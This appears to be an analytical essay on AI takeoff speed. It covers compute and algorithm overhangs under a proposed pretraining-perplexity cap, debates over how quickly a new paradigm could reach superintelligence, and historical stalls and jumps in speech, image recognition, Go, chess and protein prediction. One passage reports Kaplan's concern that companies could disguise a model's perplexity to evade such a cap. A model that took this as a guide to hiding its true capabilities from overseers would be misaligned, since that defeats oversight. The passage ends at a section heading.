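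A cap creates a different overhang than a missing discovery does. When a discovery is missing, companies can accumulate compute but lack the method to use it. Under a cap, they can also keep finding better methods and leave them unused. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, warn that someone could leak or steal these methods. A company that broke the cap, or was allowed to exceed it after a rule change, could also return quickly to something close to the original trend.

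Genewein and colleagues' growth rates allow a rough estimate of how much builds up. If compute grows 3.75-fold a year and better algorithms triple its effect each year, a two-year cap on results leaves companies with about 127 times the effective compute they may use. The reserve is ninefold if only algorithms improve during the cap, and 14-fold if only compute grows. Forethought's analysis suggests that ninefold is too high, because many algorithmic gains appear only as compute grows. For the same reason, Forethought expects limits on the size of training runs to work better than people had thought, and limits on algorithmic research alone to work worse while training runs keep growing.

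Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the attempt to find a shared measure and published Anthropic's own figures, but objected that perplexity doesn't measure anything a model learns after pretraining. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives his examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 have almost the same pretraining result, but score 127 and 142.5 on a general measure of capability. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than the reasoning model o3, but scores 137 against o3's 149. A perplexity limit would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

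Kaplan expects companies under such a limit to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce AI that acts against human intentions. He also thinks they could alter training to make a model's perplexity look worse without weakening the model. They might also use the time to find better training methods, according to Lorica's summary of Kaplan's points in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026).

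OpenAI's history supports the first of these predictions. Its published figures show little improvement in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and thezvi infers that nearly all of its progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from later training. Nobody had imposed a cap, but the effect was similar, and the models kept getting better. A limit on perplexity alone might therefore shift the main source of progress from pretraining to reinforcement learning, while unused pretraining methods accumulated. If the companies then lifted the limit, they could apply several years of improved reinforcement learning to much better base models all at once.

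Larsen and colleagues share some of these concerns. They think today's base models may already be good enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could probably build smarter systems despite the cap. They still favor the proposal, preferably with limits on research into better pretraining methods. In their view, an overhang makes a pause harmful only if the faster progress afterward does more harm than the extra time does good. Someone who wants that time would see the years a field loses when compute stops growing as a benefit.

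A deliberate stall also has an advantage over an accidental one, because the people who impose it can lift it gradually. Raising the limit in small steps would spread the gains from a 127-fold reserve over several years. But every company holding unused methods would have to keep to the schedule, and any one of them could make most of the jump at once by breaking it.

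## How quickly a new method overtakes the old one

An overhang of spare chips produces a jump only if a new method can use them soon after it is discovered. A method that needs ten years of refinement will probably overtake the old one gradually, however many spare chips there are. Forecasts of the time from discovery to overtaking range from less than a week to decades. Much of the disagreement is about how much compute the method needs when it first works and how useful its early versions are.

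### Byrnes's forecast of two years or less

Steven Byrnes forecasts the shortest transition. In *Foom & Doom 1* ("foom" is slang for a sudden rise to superintelligence), he guesses that a new paradigm is 5 to 25 years away. He expects it to reach superintelligence, meaning AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field, only 0 to 2 years after seeming irrelevant to AGI. At the short end, a single training run would be enough. He estimates that this transition would require 0 to 30 person-years of research, compared with millions in AI 2027, a scenario in which LLMs lead to superintelligence.

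Byrnes thinks the human cortex, which consists of about 100 million similar units, is more or less one algorithm that learns from scratch. The instructions for building a brain fit in a fairly small genome, and evolution changed little between chimpanzees and humans. Yet humans used this one design to invent farming, science and rockets. Byrnes concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that LLMs lack and nobody has found. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories of the cortex, and the simulations based on them are rudimentary.

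He also guesses that one gaming graphics card could train a human-level AI from scratch, and that the new paradigm would need a thousandth of the compute that went into LLMs in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so a thousandth is 2 × 10^22. Ten H100 chips at full speed could do that in 23 days, which roughly matches the couple of weeks he expects such training to take. He bases these guesses on his views about how the brain computes, which he defends elsewhere.

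The short path to superintelligence depends more on how the system learns than on the cheap experiments that low compute would allow. LLMs become useful early because they imitate human text, but Byrnes thinks they stop improving near the level of existing human knowledge. He compares the new paradigm to AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself. Such a system has to reach human-level understanding without imitating people. Byrnes thinks a system that can do this can keep improving with little further research, especially since developers can also make it larger, run it faster and run more copies of it.

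Few people will notice or pay for a new paradigm until it does something LLMs can't, and Byrnes thinks its development will be almost finished by then. He therefore expects superintelligence to arrive in a world much like today's, perhaps before anyone has released a product based on the new paradigm.

He challenges people who expect a slower climb to name a bottleneck that would let the new paradigm do impressive things but keep it below superintelligence even after hundreds of person-years of work. He can't think of one. If researchers did get stuck, they could consult about 100,000 papers on the details of the brain, which he calls a "neuroscience overhang." He concedes that profitable technologies rarely have sudden breakthroughs that could have come many years earlier, with exceptions that include wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin.

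### Greenblatt's reply

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote in a comment on *Foom & Doom 1* that he expects people to build weaker versions of any new paradigm before the complete one, and to combine them with LLMs or other existing techniques. Progress might speed up, but it would partly blend into the earlier trend.

A method with a simple core can still take a long time to develop. Greenblatt thinks a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern LLMs, but LLMs still took many years of research to reach their present level. He also thinks the brain is much more complex than an LLM.

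Even if the brain makes little use of imitation, AI developers could add more of it. Greenblatt suggested that a brain-like system might do better after 10^26 FLOP of training on the best human data, and so become useful earlier. Byrnes replied that imitation might do harm, because an LLM learns to repeat things it doesn't understand in similar contexts, while a person asks what they mean. Greenblatt countered that people do learn a lot from other people's examples, whatever that process is called, and that AI systems can learn from far more examples than any person could.

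Greenblatt suggests that the bottleneck could be efficiency. To match top experts, the first systems of the new kind might need a thousand times more compute than a human brain uses in a lifetime. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate for current AI, closing that gap would take about six years. AIs that do research could shorten that, and Byrnes doubts that rates measured on LLMs apply to a different paradigm. Greenblatt himself expects only that, more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone will use a much larger cluster to train a system that automates big parts of AI research.

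Another commenter argued that the brain's algorithm probably combines many separate improvements, because natural selection proceeds by small steps that each have to be useful. If there are 20, an AI with a few of them might be impressive but expensive, or about as capable as an unskilled worker, and finding the rest could take years. Someone else replied that copying a finished machine is different from evolving it, since a person who rebuilds a modern steam engine piece by piece may find that nothing works until the last piece is in place. Both accounts are possible, and we can't tell which is right from the simplicity of the brain's design, because even a small genome has room for 20 improvements.

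### How much compute it takes to pass through the human range

Greenblatt also disputes the comparison with AlphaZero. Chess and Go programs took many years to go from weak to superhuman play, and some that relied on human games and rules of thumb came fairly close to the best players.

Greenblatt uses AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go from self-play, to estimate how quickly skill rises with compute. Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, its rating rose from about that of the 1,000th-best human to somewhat above that of the best. If there are 100,000 to a million serious Go players, it gained about 1.9 standard deviations of human skill with slightly less than three times the compute, or about 4 standard deviations for each tenfold increase. Because progress within a single run can look misleadingly fast, and the final version used a larger network and much more training,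 Greenblatt settles on 2 to 4 standard deviations per tenfold increase.

Going from a skilled player (2 standard deviations above the median) to a strongly superhuman one (7.5 above) would then take roughly 30 to 300 times more compute. For AI in general, he expects slower gains around the level of top human experts, about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, the same improvement would take about 38,000 times more compute.

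How long a new method takes to overtake the old one depends on the scale at which it starts. The table assumes that the largest cluster has 100,000 chips, that available compute grows 4.1-fold a year, and that the method doesn't improve. It excludes the time needed for training runs.

| Extra compute needed for the climb | Method first works on 10 chips | On a tenth of the largest cluster | Only on the whole cluster |
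|---|---|---|---|
| 30-fold | Available at once | 9 months | 2.4 years |
| 300-fold | Available at once | 2.4 years | 4.0 years |
| 38,000-fold | 11 months | 5.8 years | 7.5 years |

If the method also became three times more efficient each year, the waits in the table would shrink by a little over 40%.

Byrnes's forecast belongs in the first column and Greenblatt's in the other two. In the first column, the climb takes less than a year even with the slow returns Greenblatt expects, because the data centers built for LLMs supply nearly all the extra compute. In the last column, it takes more than two years even with returns as fast as AlphaGo Zero's. The size at which a new paradigm first works therefore matters at least as much as how steeply it improves, and nobody can observe that size in advance. Greenblatt's main reason for expecting a large size is that developers with big clusters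 will use them to get results early, before the method is efficient. That seems likely if they already believe in the method, and less likely if it looks as obscure as Byrnes expects.

### Christiano and Yudkowsky on slightly worse systems

Greenblatt's reply builds on Paul Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. Christiano argued that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that transforms the world almost as much. The argument relies heavily on investors' incentive to fund the weaker AI first. Suppose a company could raise some amount of money to train an AI capable of taking over the world. Six months earlier, someone could have raised half as much, trained a weaker AI that transformed the economy, and collected six months of enormous profits.

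The usual counterexample is that humans achieved vastly more than chimpanzees after a fairly small change in the brain. Christiano replied that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI developers try to make their systems useful. So if general intelligence is very valuable, developers will accept high costs or slow speeds to get a crude version early.

Responding to the essay in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky accepts that a slightly worse system will exist but not that it must have nearly the same effect. An hour before the first nuclear reactor could sustain a chain reaction, its builders had a reactor that almost could. If each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times the size of the last, about one neutron in 22,000 remains after 10,000 generations, whereas at 1.001 times the number grows about 22,000-fold. Yudkowsky expects a similar threshold in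 AI that improves itself. He also points out that a year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency with 95% of its ideas handled a tenth as many transactions.

Yudkowsky argues that what evolution selected for doesn't matter to the chimpanzee comparison. Evolution produced humans by adding a few genes to an animal adapted to a chimpanzee's way of life, so a small change to a design can hugely increase its generality. This is good evidence that such changes exist, but weaker evidence that AI developers will find one suddenly, since they may approach it by a different route.

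In the discussion that followed, Christiano predicted that AI would move slowly through the human range on many tasks. After matching people at some kind of work, it would take about a year, rather than weeks, to become twice as useful. He thought an abrupt change depended mainly on whether developers built the first version before or after it would have a very large impact. He expected a leap like AlphaGo's to be less likely for AGI, because Go programs improved quickly when a large, well-funded team took over from lone programmers, while AGI developers would be competing with an industry that had already invested trillions of dollars.

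Christiano and Yudkowsky used Codex, OpenAI's 2021 programming assistant, as their example of a first version. Christiano said it was not yet useful, but he expected coding assistants to improve gradually and eventually speed up programming a great deal. Coding agents have since developed much as he predicted. Yudkowsky also expected Codex to improve, but in jumps, and he doesn't think useful early systems rule out a sudden change later.

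Byrnes can accept Christiano's account of LLMs, too. He expects the first version of a different paradigm to matter only when nearly complete, because LLMs will already do everything its weaker versions could do. His compute estimate also weakens Christiano's argument about investors. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, running ten H100s for 23 days costs about $17,000, so developers wouldn't need a half-sized version to raise money. If the first training run costs billions, they will need investors and probably revenue from earlier versions, and Christiano's argument becomes much stronger.

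### From the Transformer to ChatGPT

Google researchers published the Transformer in June 2017, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, almost five and a half years later. Scott Alexander argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that most of this time went into scaling up, which companies wouldn't have to repeat for a new paradigm. If someone found one in 2030, he thinks any leading company willing to bet on it could quickly supply enough compute to train models the size of a human brain.

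GPT-4, which OpenAI probably trained mostly in 2022, took about 500,000 times as much compute as all the models in the original Transformer paper combined. At 4.1-fold a year, the compute behind a typical notable model would have grown only about 1,160-fold in five years. The remaining factor of about 430 reflects how much more compute OpenAI put into a single model than most developers did. Some of the delay therefore came from having to build better chips, and some from having to convince people to spend the money.

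A company with 100,000 H100s to spare, running at 40% of full speed, could now do all the computation used to train GPT-4 in about six days. If a new method needed no more compute than that, hardware would add almost nothing to the time it took to overtake the old one.

But developers were also learning what to do with the Transformer. It began as a translation system, and OpenAI's first GPT, a general language model built on it, came a year later. GPT-2 followed in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020. ChatGPT came two and a half years after GPT-3, so developers had a very large and fairly capable model for nearly half of the time between the Transformer and ChatGPT. During that time, OpenAI worked out how to turn such a model into a helpful assistant by training it on human feedback. Alexander counts this as a separate discovery in his own list of landmarks. Extra chips in 2017 might have led to it sooner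 by showing earlier what large models could do, but someone would still have had to come up with the idea.

Going from the original Transformer to GPT-4 took five and a half years and nearly six tenfold increases in compute. If researchers repeated those increases with a new method and spent two months testing and repairing it after each one, they would need about a year. If they then needed another year for a discovery comparable to training on human feedback, the total would be two years. This estimate is rough, since the two-month figure is invented and a method with unfamiliar failures could take much longer, but Alexander is probably right that a repeat would be considerably faster.

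Byrnes says in *Foom & Doom 1* that LLMs took five years to go from not existing in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023. He expects the next paradigm to move faster because huge data centers and a large pool of specialists already exist.

### Whether seven years is plausible

Bouchard (2025), in *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely*, argued that even if someone soon found a paradigm better than LLMs, it was extremely unlikely to go from conception to a working AGI within seven years. Bouchard gave no probability for this step, but also used "extremely unlikely" for AGI by 2032, and put the chance of that at well under 0.1%.

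Byrnes objected in the comments, citing LLMs. He said the paradigm existed in little more than a paper or two in 2018. Within seven years it had attracted hundreds of billions of dollars and some 40,000 papers, and its systems had solved new problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. He argued that a prediction of this in 2018 would have sounded absurd. He thought about 50-50 was a reasonable starting estimate for seven years, and said he wouldn't have argued with an estimate below 20%.

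Bouchard replied that LLMs hadn't become AGI in those seven years. If they do lead to AGI, it will have taken longer than that, and if they don't, their progress is little evidence of how long a successful paradigm takes. Bouchard also gave slower examples, such as the roughly four decades between the invention of backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, and AlexNet. Yann LeCun said in 2024 that his 2022 plan for human-level AI would take at least another decade and probably much longer.

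They were partly timing different periods. Byrnes agrees that going from a paradigm's first obscure paper to superintelligence takes much more than seven years. His claim is about the time after the last obscure paper, when people start to see that the paradigm works. He added that somebody may have discovered the right paradigm ten or more years ago and been improving it unnoticed ever since.

Deep learning had both intervals, with about forty years between backpropagation and AlexNet and ten more between AlexNet and ChatGPT. Bouchard's long interval is fairly common, but we can infer little from it about how much warning people would get, because most of it may already have passed. Byrnes's two years would be much faster than any example either of them gave, and his forecast depends on the brain's algorithm being an unusually good and cheap target. The history of LLMs supports his argument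 that seven years is possible, but not that two years is.

### Whether companies could simply switch

In Alexander's scenario, companies turn to alternatives only when LLMs stop improving, and they lose just a few months to confusion. This requires a replacement to be ready by then. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, he notes that past paradigms allowed scaling to continue after an older method could no longer turn extra compute into results efficiently. He therefore thinks extrapolating the current trend is the best forecast, even for people who doubt that LLMs can reach AGI.

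If companies ignored the alternatives until LLMs stalled, one of them might by then be far better than LLMs at the largest scale, as a Transformer discovered in 2023 would have been far better than an LSTM. Switching to it would produce a jump. Progress would resume at the old level only if the replacement were barely better than LLMs when companies adopted it.

Modest testing could keep the jump small. Suppose a company tests alternatives at one-hundredth the size of its largest training runs, and a method's advantage grows with compute as the Transformer's did. A method that only matches LLMs in the test would have about a fivefold advantage at full scale, equal to about eight months of overall progress. If the tests were one ten-thousandth of full size, the advantage would be about 24-fold, or about sixteen months of progress. A company that ran such tests regularly and adopted the first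 method to match LLMs would get something close to Alexander's hand-off, as long as the method scaled like the Transformer.

Alexander's argument is weaker in claiming that the confusion would last only a few months. Trying every available proposal would end it that quickly only if one of them worked. If none did, the field would be back to waiting for a discovery, and judging by the Transformer's age, there is only an even chance of another that large within nine years. Alexander's conclusion depends on the right idea already existing in a form that companies can recognize.

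Byrnes's scenario could begin the same way. He thinks the right idea may already exist in obscure papers, neglected because it performs worse than LLMs. A company desperate for a replacement would be more willing to work on it seriously. If the idea also needs as little compute as Byrnes thinks, that company would have thousands of times more chips than necessary, and the few months of confusion would end in a very large jump.

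## Stalls and jumps in the history of AI

Several branches of AI have gone through a slow period that ended when a new method arrived. Most of the steps that followed equaled about three to fourteen years of earlier progress. The largest came in fields that had built up computing power or data that older methods couldn't use well. A long slow period was not enough by itself to produce a big jump.

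### Speech and image recognition

Researchers often measure speech recognition by the share of words a system gets wrong in Switchboard, a collection of recorded telephone conversations. The best systems got more than 40% wrong in the mid-1990s, about 19% in 2000 and about 15% in 2004. Progress then slowed for about seven years. Most systems identified sounds with a statistical method called Gaussian mixtures, and refining it was producing smaller and smaller improvements.

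In 2011, researchers at Microsoft replaced the mixtures with a deep neural network. With about 300 hours of training speech, the error rate fell from 23.6% to 16.1%. The older method reached only 17.1% with about 2,000 hours. If error rates normally fall by a fixed percentage each year, this improvement equaled about three years of progress at the average pace since the mid-1990s, or six at the slower pace of 2000 to 2004.

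The record itself barely moved in 2011, because elaborate systems that combined several older recognizers had already reached an error rate of about 15%. But deep networks kept improving, to about 8% in 2015 and 5% in 2017, roughly the level of professional transcribers. This more than made up for the slow years if progress is measured against the pace of 2000 to 2004, which would have led to an error rate of about 7% in 2017. But it was not enough to catch up with the faster pace since the mid-1990s, which would have led to a little over 3%.

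ImageNet, the best-known image recognition contest, saw a jump in 2012, but it had begun only in 2010, too recently to show a long slow period beforehand. Programs had five guesses to label each photograph. The winner got 28.2% wrong in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012, according to AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*, AlexNet got only 16.4% wrong. The runner-up, which used older methods, did slightly worse than the 2011 winner.

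AlexNet's improvement equaled about four years of earlier progress measured in percentage points, or five measured in percentage reductions. AI Impacts therefore doesn't class it as a jump of more than ten years, though two years of contests are weak evidence of a trend.

AlexNet was a moderate step when it appeared, but it began a much faster trend, and the networks that came after it brought more progress than it did. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* uses a slightly better AlexNet error rate of 15.3% and puts the best error rate in 2015 at 4.5%, a little better than its benchmark for a skilled person. At the pace before AlexNet, that reduction would have taken about 14 years. Entropic Thoughts' *What Does an AI Revolution Look Like?* notes that only one or two of the competition's attempts in 2012 used deep learning, and that almost everyone used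 it the next year.

### Go and chess

AI progress on the board game Go had two slow periods, and the first is the clearest example of a compute overhang in the history of AI. Go players start at a rank of about 30 kyu, work down to 1 kyu, and then move up through the amateur dan ranks. A difference of one rank is worth roughly one handicap stone, an extra piece that the weaker player puts on the board before the game starts.

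According to the British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs*, a London program played at about 20 to 25 kyu in 1973. In 1997, the best program beat two of three trainee professionals with an 11-stone handicap. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* rates that result at about 6 kyu. Programs therefore gained about 0.7 ranks a year from 1973 to 1997.

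Progress in Go programs then slowed. A Taiwanese foundation offered over a million dollars for a program that could beat trainee players without a handicap. When it ended the contest after 2001, programs had won only the prizes for handicaps of 11 stones or more. *Trends and Observations in Computer Go*, by the Go programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto, describes progress before 2006 as "a snail's pace". Processors were still doubling in speed every two years, but the best programs gained little or nothing from the extra speed.

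In 2006, Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published the method now called Monte Carlo tree search. In its basic form, a program plays many random games from the current position to the end, and spends more time on the moves that have turned out well so far. Faster chips allow more games and therefore better moves. Two years later, a Go program called MoGo, running on an 800-node supercomputer, beat a strong professional who had given it a nine-stone handicap. The professional estimated its strength at 2 to 3 amateur dan.

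That was seven or eight ranks above the 1997 level, a gain that would have taken about 9 to 14 years at the earlier pace. It took 11, so tree search had put Go programs roughly back on their old trend. These figures are rough, because a player who knew a program's weaknesses could give it a much larger handicap. In 1998, very strong players still beat programs with 25 to 30 extra stones.

Chess is a useful comparison because chess programs ran on the same chips as Go programs. Chess search methods had always become stronger with faster processors, so there was no unused computing power for a better idea to exploit. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found that the rating of the best program on a long-running Swedish list rose in nearly a straight line from 1984 to 2018. The largest jump, equal to four years of progress, came in 2008, partly because the list's testers had moved to new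 hardware. (This appears to be the jump that AI Impacts elsewhere dates to 2007 and puts at a bit over five years.) Chess had many more programmers than Go, which may also have smoothed its progress.

Go's second slow period was shorter. With tree search, the handicap that programs needed to beat professionals fell from nine stones in 2008 to seven in 2010, four in 2012 and three in June 2013. Little changed over the next two years. According to the University of Alberta, top professionals could still give the best programs a three-stone handicap and win just before AlphaGo. In October 2015, one of the best programs lost a match to a German amateur champion.

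AlphaGo, from Google DeepMind, combined tree search with deep networks that suggested moves and judged positions. It beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one in March 2016. Its advance over earlier programs equalled about two and a half to five years of progress at the 2008–2013 pace, depending on which programs define the trend and whether they really needed three handicap stones or four. AlphaGo surprised many people, but extending the fastest version of the trend from June 2013 would have predicted equality with top professionals at the end of 2015, roughly when AlphaGo arrived.

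The new method then improved quickly, and in January 2017 a later version of AlphaGo won all 60 of its fast online games against top professionals. But AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) finds that Go programs took more than 30 years to progress from beginner to superhuman level. The same progress took about 49 years in chess, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*, but only three on ImageNet.

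### Protein structures

Proteins are chains of smaller molecules that fold into complicated shapes. Every two years since 1994, researchers in a contest called CASP have tried to predict shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published. The contest's main score runs from 0 to 100, and a score of about 90 is comparable to a laboratory measurement. In the hardest category, for proteins unlike any whose shape is known, the best groups' typical scores stayed between about 30 and 40 from 2006 to 2016. DeepMind's AlphaFold reached nearly 60 in 2018, and a redesigned AlphaFold reached 87 in 2020.

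The 47-point rise from 2016 to 2020 equalled at least 25 years of earlier progress. Even if the typical score in 1994 had been zero, the average gain up to 2016 would have been less than two points a year. Each contest uses different proteins, so the scores aren't perfectly comparable, but no plausible correction would make the rise small.

People who followed a more specialized measure had some warning, because it began to improve before AlphaFold. The measure is how accurately the best methods predict which parts of a protein chain touch each other, which is one part of the problem. This accuracy rose from about 27% in 2014 to 47% in 2016 and 70% in 2018, largely because researchers found better ways to compare related proteins and then applied deep networks to the comparisons.

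AlphaFold also drew on data and methods that had accumulated for other reasons while structure prediction was making little progress. Biologists had spent decades measuring protein structures, and a public archive held about 170,000 of them by 2020. Gene sequencing had produced a vast number of related protein sequences to compare. AlphaFold's 2020 version relied heavily on attention, a technique researchers had developed for language.

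### The cases compared

The table summarizes these histories. The steps are my estimates from the figures above and could easily be off by half.

| Series | Slow period | What ended it | Step, in years of earlier progress | Time for the new method to mature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | 2004–2011 | Deep networks | 3–6 | 6 years, to transcriber level |
| Image recognition | None visible in two years of data | AlexNet, 2012 | 4–5 | 3 years, to human level |
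| Go, first slow period | 1997–2006 | Tree search | 9–14, over two years | 7 years, to within about three stones of professionals |
| Go, second slow period | 2013–2015 | AlphaGo | 2.5–5 | 15 months from first beating a professional to dominance |
| Protein structures | 2006–2016 | Deep networks, then AlphaFold | At least 25, over four years | 4 years |
| Chess | None | – | 4 (largest jump) | – |

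None of the new methods took decades to mature once it clearly worked. The fastest took over a year, with a large company behind it. Most of the jumps were somewhat larger than the Transformer's, which was worth roughly six months to two years of progress at the earlier rate. This is partly because language modeling was already moving very fast before 2017, so the same improvement equals fewer years of progress there.

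Deep learning was behind four of the five steps, all within about a decade, so the table is probably better read as two discoveries, one of which spread from field to field, than as five independent ones. Speech researchers did not have to wait for a new idea about speech, and protein researchers eventually borrowed one from work on language. A field may be able to end a stall quickly if someone else has already found the method, but not if every field is waiting for the same discovery.

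### The AI winters and the neglect of neural networks

AI has had two famous slumps, known as AI winters. The first lasted from roughly 1974 to 1980. In Britain, a 1973 report by the mathematician James Lighthill argued that AI had failed to deliver on its promises, and the government cut support for most of the field. The American military's research agency also reduced its spending. Funding returned in the early 1980s because companies wanted expert systems, programs that apply rules drawn from interviews with specialists.

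The second AI winter began around 1987 and lasted into the early 1990s. Expert systems were expensive to maintain and failed in situations their rules did not cover. Many ran on Lisp machines, computers built to run Lisp, the programming language AI researchers preferred. The market for these machines collapsed once ordinary workstations matched their speed at a much lower price.

Both AI winters ended projects, companies and careers, but processors kept improving because people were buying computers for offices and homes, and later for video games. The one part of the hardware industry that depended on AI did not survive. Today's largest data centers also depend on AI, so the winters are weaker evidence than they may seem that a compute overhang would grow during a future stall.

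AI capabilities can keep improving when funding falls. The chess ratings, which begin in 1984, show no interruption in progress during the second winter, and speech recognition improved a great deal in the 1990s. Neither recovery began with a sudden jump in what AI could do. After the first winter, expert systems brought money back within a few years, but they were useful only for narrow tasks. After the second, confidence returned gradually as statistical methods found practical uses.

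Neural networks went through a longer decline. In 1969, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book about what simple networks could not do, and most researchers turned to other approaches. Interest revived in 1986, when a widely read paper showed how to train networks with several layers by backpropagation. By the late 1990s, a network called LeNet could read handwritten checks, but many researchers preferred methods that were easier to train and worked about as well. A small group continued to work on neural networks through the 2000s.

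Scott Alexander's list puts 43 years between multi-layer networks and modern deep learning. AlexNet's step of four to five years was modest because chips had only recently become fast enough to train it. If unused resources had been building up for all 43 years, the jump should have been enormous. Training AlexNet took about 5 × 10^17 FLOP, which two gaming graphics cards completed in under a week. A 1998 desktop processor, doing perhaps 300 million operations a second, would have needed about 50 years. The training set of 1.2 million labeled photographs also did not exist until about 2009.

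Nvidia made its graphics chips much easier to program for other purposes in 2007, and AlexNet won the ImageNet image-recognition competition five years later. The field had undervalued neural networks for decades, but they had been capable of winning on a task this large for only a few years. With more researchers in the 1990s, the field might have developed better training methods sooner, but it could not have run AlexNet on the computers of the time.

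### Whether longer waits led to larger steps

In the table, larger steps tend to follow longer slow periods. The steps in images and in Go's second episode, each five years or less, followed little or no measured slowdown, while tree search and AlphaFold each followed about a decade of slowdown. Speech is the exception, with a fairly small step after a seven-year wait.

Part of this pattern comes from measuring jumps in years of progress at the earlier average rate. A long stall lowers that rate, so the next jump counts for more years. Suppose a new method adds ten points to a score that had been rising by two a year, a jump worth five years. If a stall had cut the average to one point a year, the same ten points would be worth ten years, although the method would be no more powerful.

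A larger study of other technologies points to both stalls and jumps. Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis argued in 2005 that technologies tend to improve in irregular steps rather than along smooth S-shaped curves. In a later paper, they gave the example of gas-discharge lamps, which lost their lead to a competing type of lamp, barely improved for almost 20 years, and then improved enough to regain the lead.

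Sood, James and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, built a statistical model of such steps and waits from the histories of 25 technologies, including lamps, printers, batteries and data storage. They counted any improvement in the best product on sale as a step. They then predicted the last five years of each history from the earlier ones. When the predictions used only past performance, their model did best, with a median error of 0.20 on a logarithmic scale. Assuming no improvement for five years came second, at 0.24. The smooth curves did worse, and an exponential trend did worst, at 0.45. Long flat periods are therefore common for individual products.

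In the model, technologies with longer waits also took larger steps. Each additional year in a technology's average past wait went with a step about 8% larger, after adjusting for its age, its competitors and other factors. The larger steps only partly offset the longer waits, so this is limited support for stall-then-jump. If the average wait grew from 5 years to 15, steps would be about 2.2 times as large but a third as frequent, and progress would be about a quarter slower. The most recent wait and the most recent step had effects of only a few percent, in opposite directions.

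Without those adjustments, the relationship reverses. Across the 25 technologies, the correlation between the typical wait and the typical step was −0.32, so technologies with longer waits tended to improve in smaller steps. Incandescent lamps improved by about 12% at a time, with almost 20 years between improvements, while fiber optics improved about ninefold every two years. A long wait can mean that resources are accumulating for a better method, but it can also mean that a technology has little room left to improve.

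These product histories are better evidence about ordinary improvements than about new paradigms, so they can't settle the question for AI. The AI cases suggest that the length of the wait isn't the only thing to consider. Before 2006, faster chips did almost nothing for Go programs, and a method that could use them then quickly made up for a decade of slow progress. Chess programs had been using the same chips all along, and no comparable jump was available. In AlexNet's case, the necessary chips hadn't been available earlier. This fits the earlier argument that built-up resources enlarge the next step only if the old method couldn't use them well.

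### How often other technologies jump

The research group AI Impacts has made the broadest attempt to measure technological jumps. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the strength of explosives. The group called a jump large if it was worth at least 100 years of earlier progress, and robust if it fell clearly outside any reasonable extension of the past trend.

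They found a jump of at least ten years' worth of progress in 20 of the 38 trends, and a large one in 15, but many of these came from patchy data. Only 12 trends had a jump that was both large and robust. Ten events caused all of those jumps, including the first transatlantic telegraph, the first nonstop flight across the Atlantic, nuclear weapons and a new family of superconductors. On average, large robust jumps accounted for 14% of the total progress in a trend.

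Even these figures are too high for technology in general, because the researchers selected cases that seemed likely to contain jumps. They started with about ninety suggestions of changes that might have been sudden, and they treat their results as a loose upper limit (AI Impacts, 2019). In the selected trends, a large robust jump happened about once per thousand years of history. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, nevertheless concluded that such jumps were more common than she had thought, partly because the team kept finding them where it had not been looking.

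The number of jumps depended heavily on the kind of measure. Single features of products, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps of at least ten years per trend, compared with 0.7 for all other measures. The six trends that tracked how well a product did its main job had two such jumps in total, neither of them large. The two AI trends in the study, chess ratings and ImageNet errors, had none. A test of how well AI does a task is probably more like those six trends than like the size of ships, which is a reason to expect fewer jumps.

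Nuclear weapons show how much the choice of metric matters. They were about 7,000 years ahead of the earlier trend in explosive power per kilogram, but they may not have made a given amount of explosive power any cheaper.

Grace also found that progress often sped up after a jump. Of the 38 trends, 15 had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors had been rising by about 0.4 degrees a year. After a jump in 1987 equal to 140 years of progress at the earlier rate, it rose by 5.7 degrees a year. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking, but image recognition after AlexNet fits the pattern well. If a new AI paradigm behaves the same way, forecasts that assume progress returns to its old rate after the first jump will be too low.

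Some jumps came from technologies that had improved steadily but could not yet do the task being measured. Airplanes got faster every year after 1903, but none could fly far enough to cross the Atlantic nonstop until 1919. The first nonstop crossing was roughly four times faster than the best passenger ship because it reflected about sixteen years of increases in speed. Grace points out that anyone who followed the speed and range of rockets could have predicted the similar jump that came with intercontinental missiles in 1957. The equivalent in AI would be a method that improves steadily on small tests for years before it can do any job that people pay for.

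*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* argues that jumps happen either because a technology does not work until all its pieces are in place, as with nuclear weapons, or because so few people are working on it that one group can make several advances in a row. The Wright brothers benefited mainly from the lack of competition. Computer Go and protein prediction also had fairly small research communities when DeepMind arrived with far more money. The second explanation implies that a similar jump is less likely in mainstream LLM research, where thousands of people are competing, but one could still happen in a neglected paradigm that a rich company suddenly takes up.

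### Stalls that never ended, and jumps that stayed narrow

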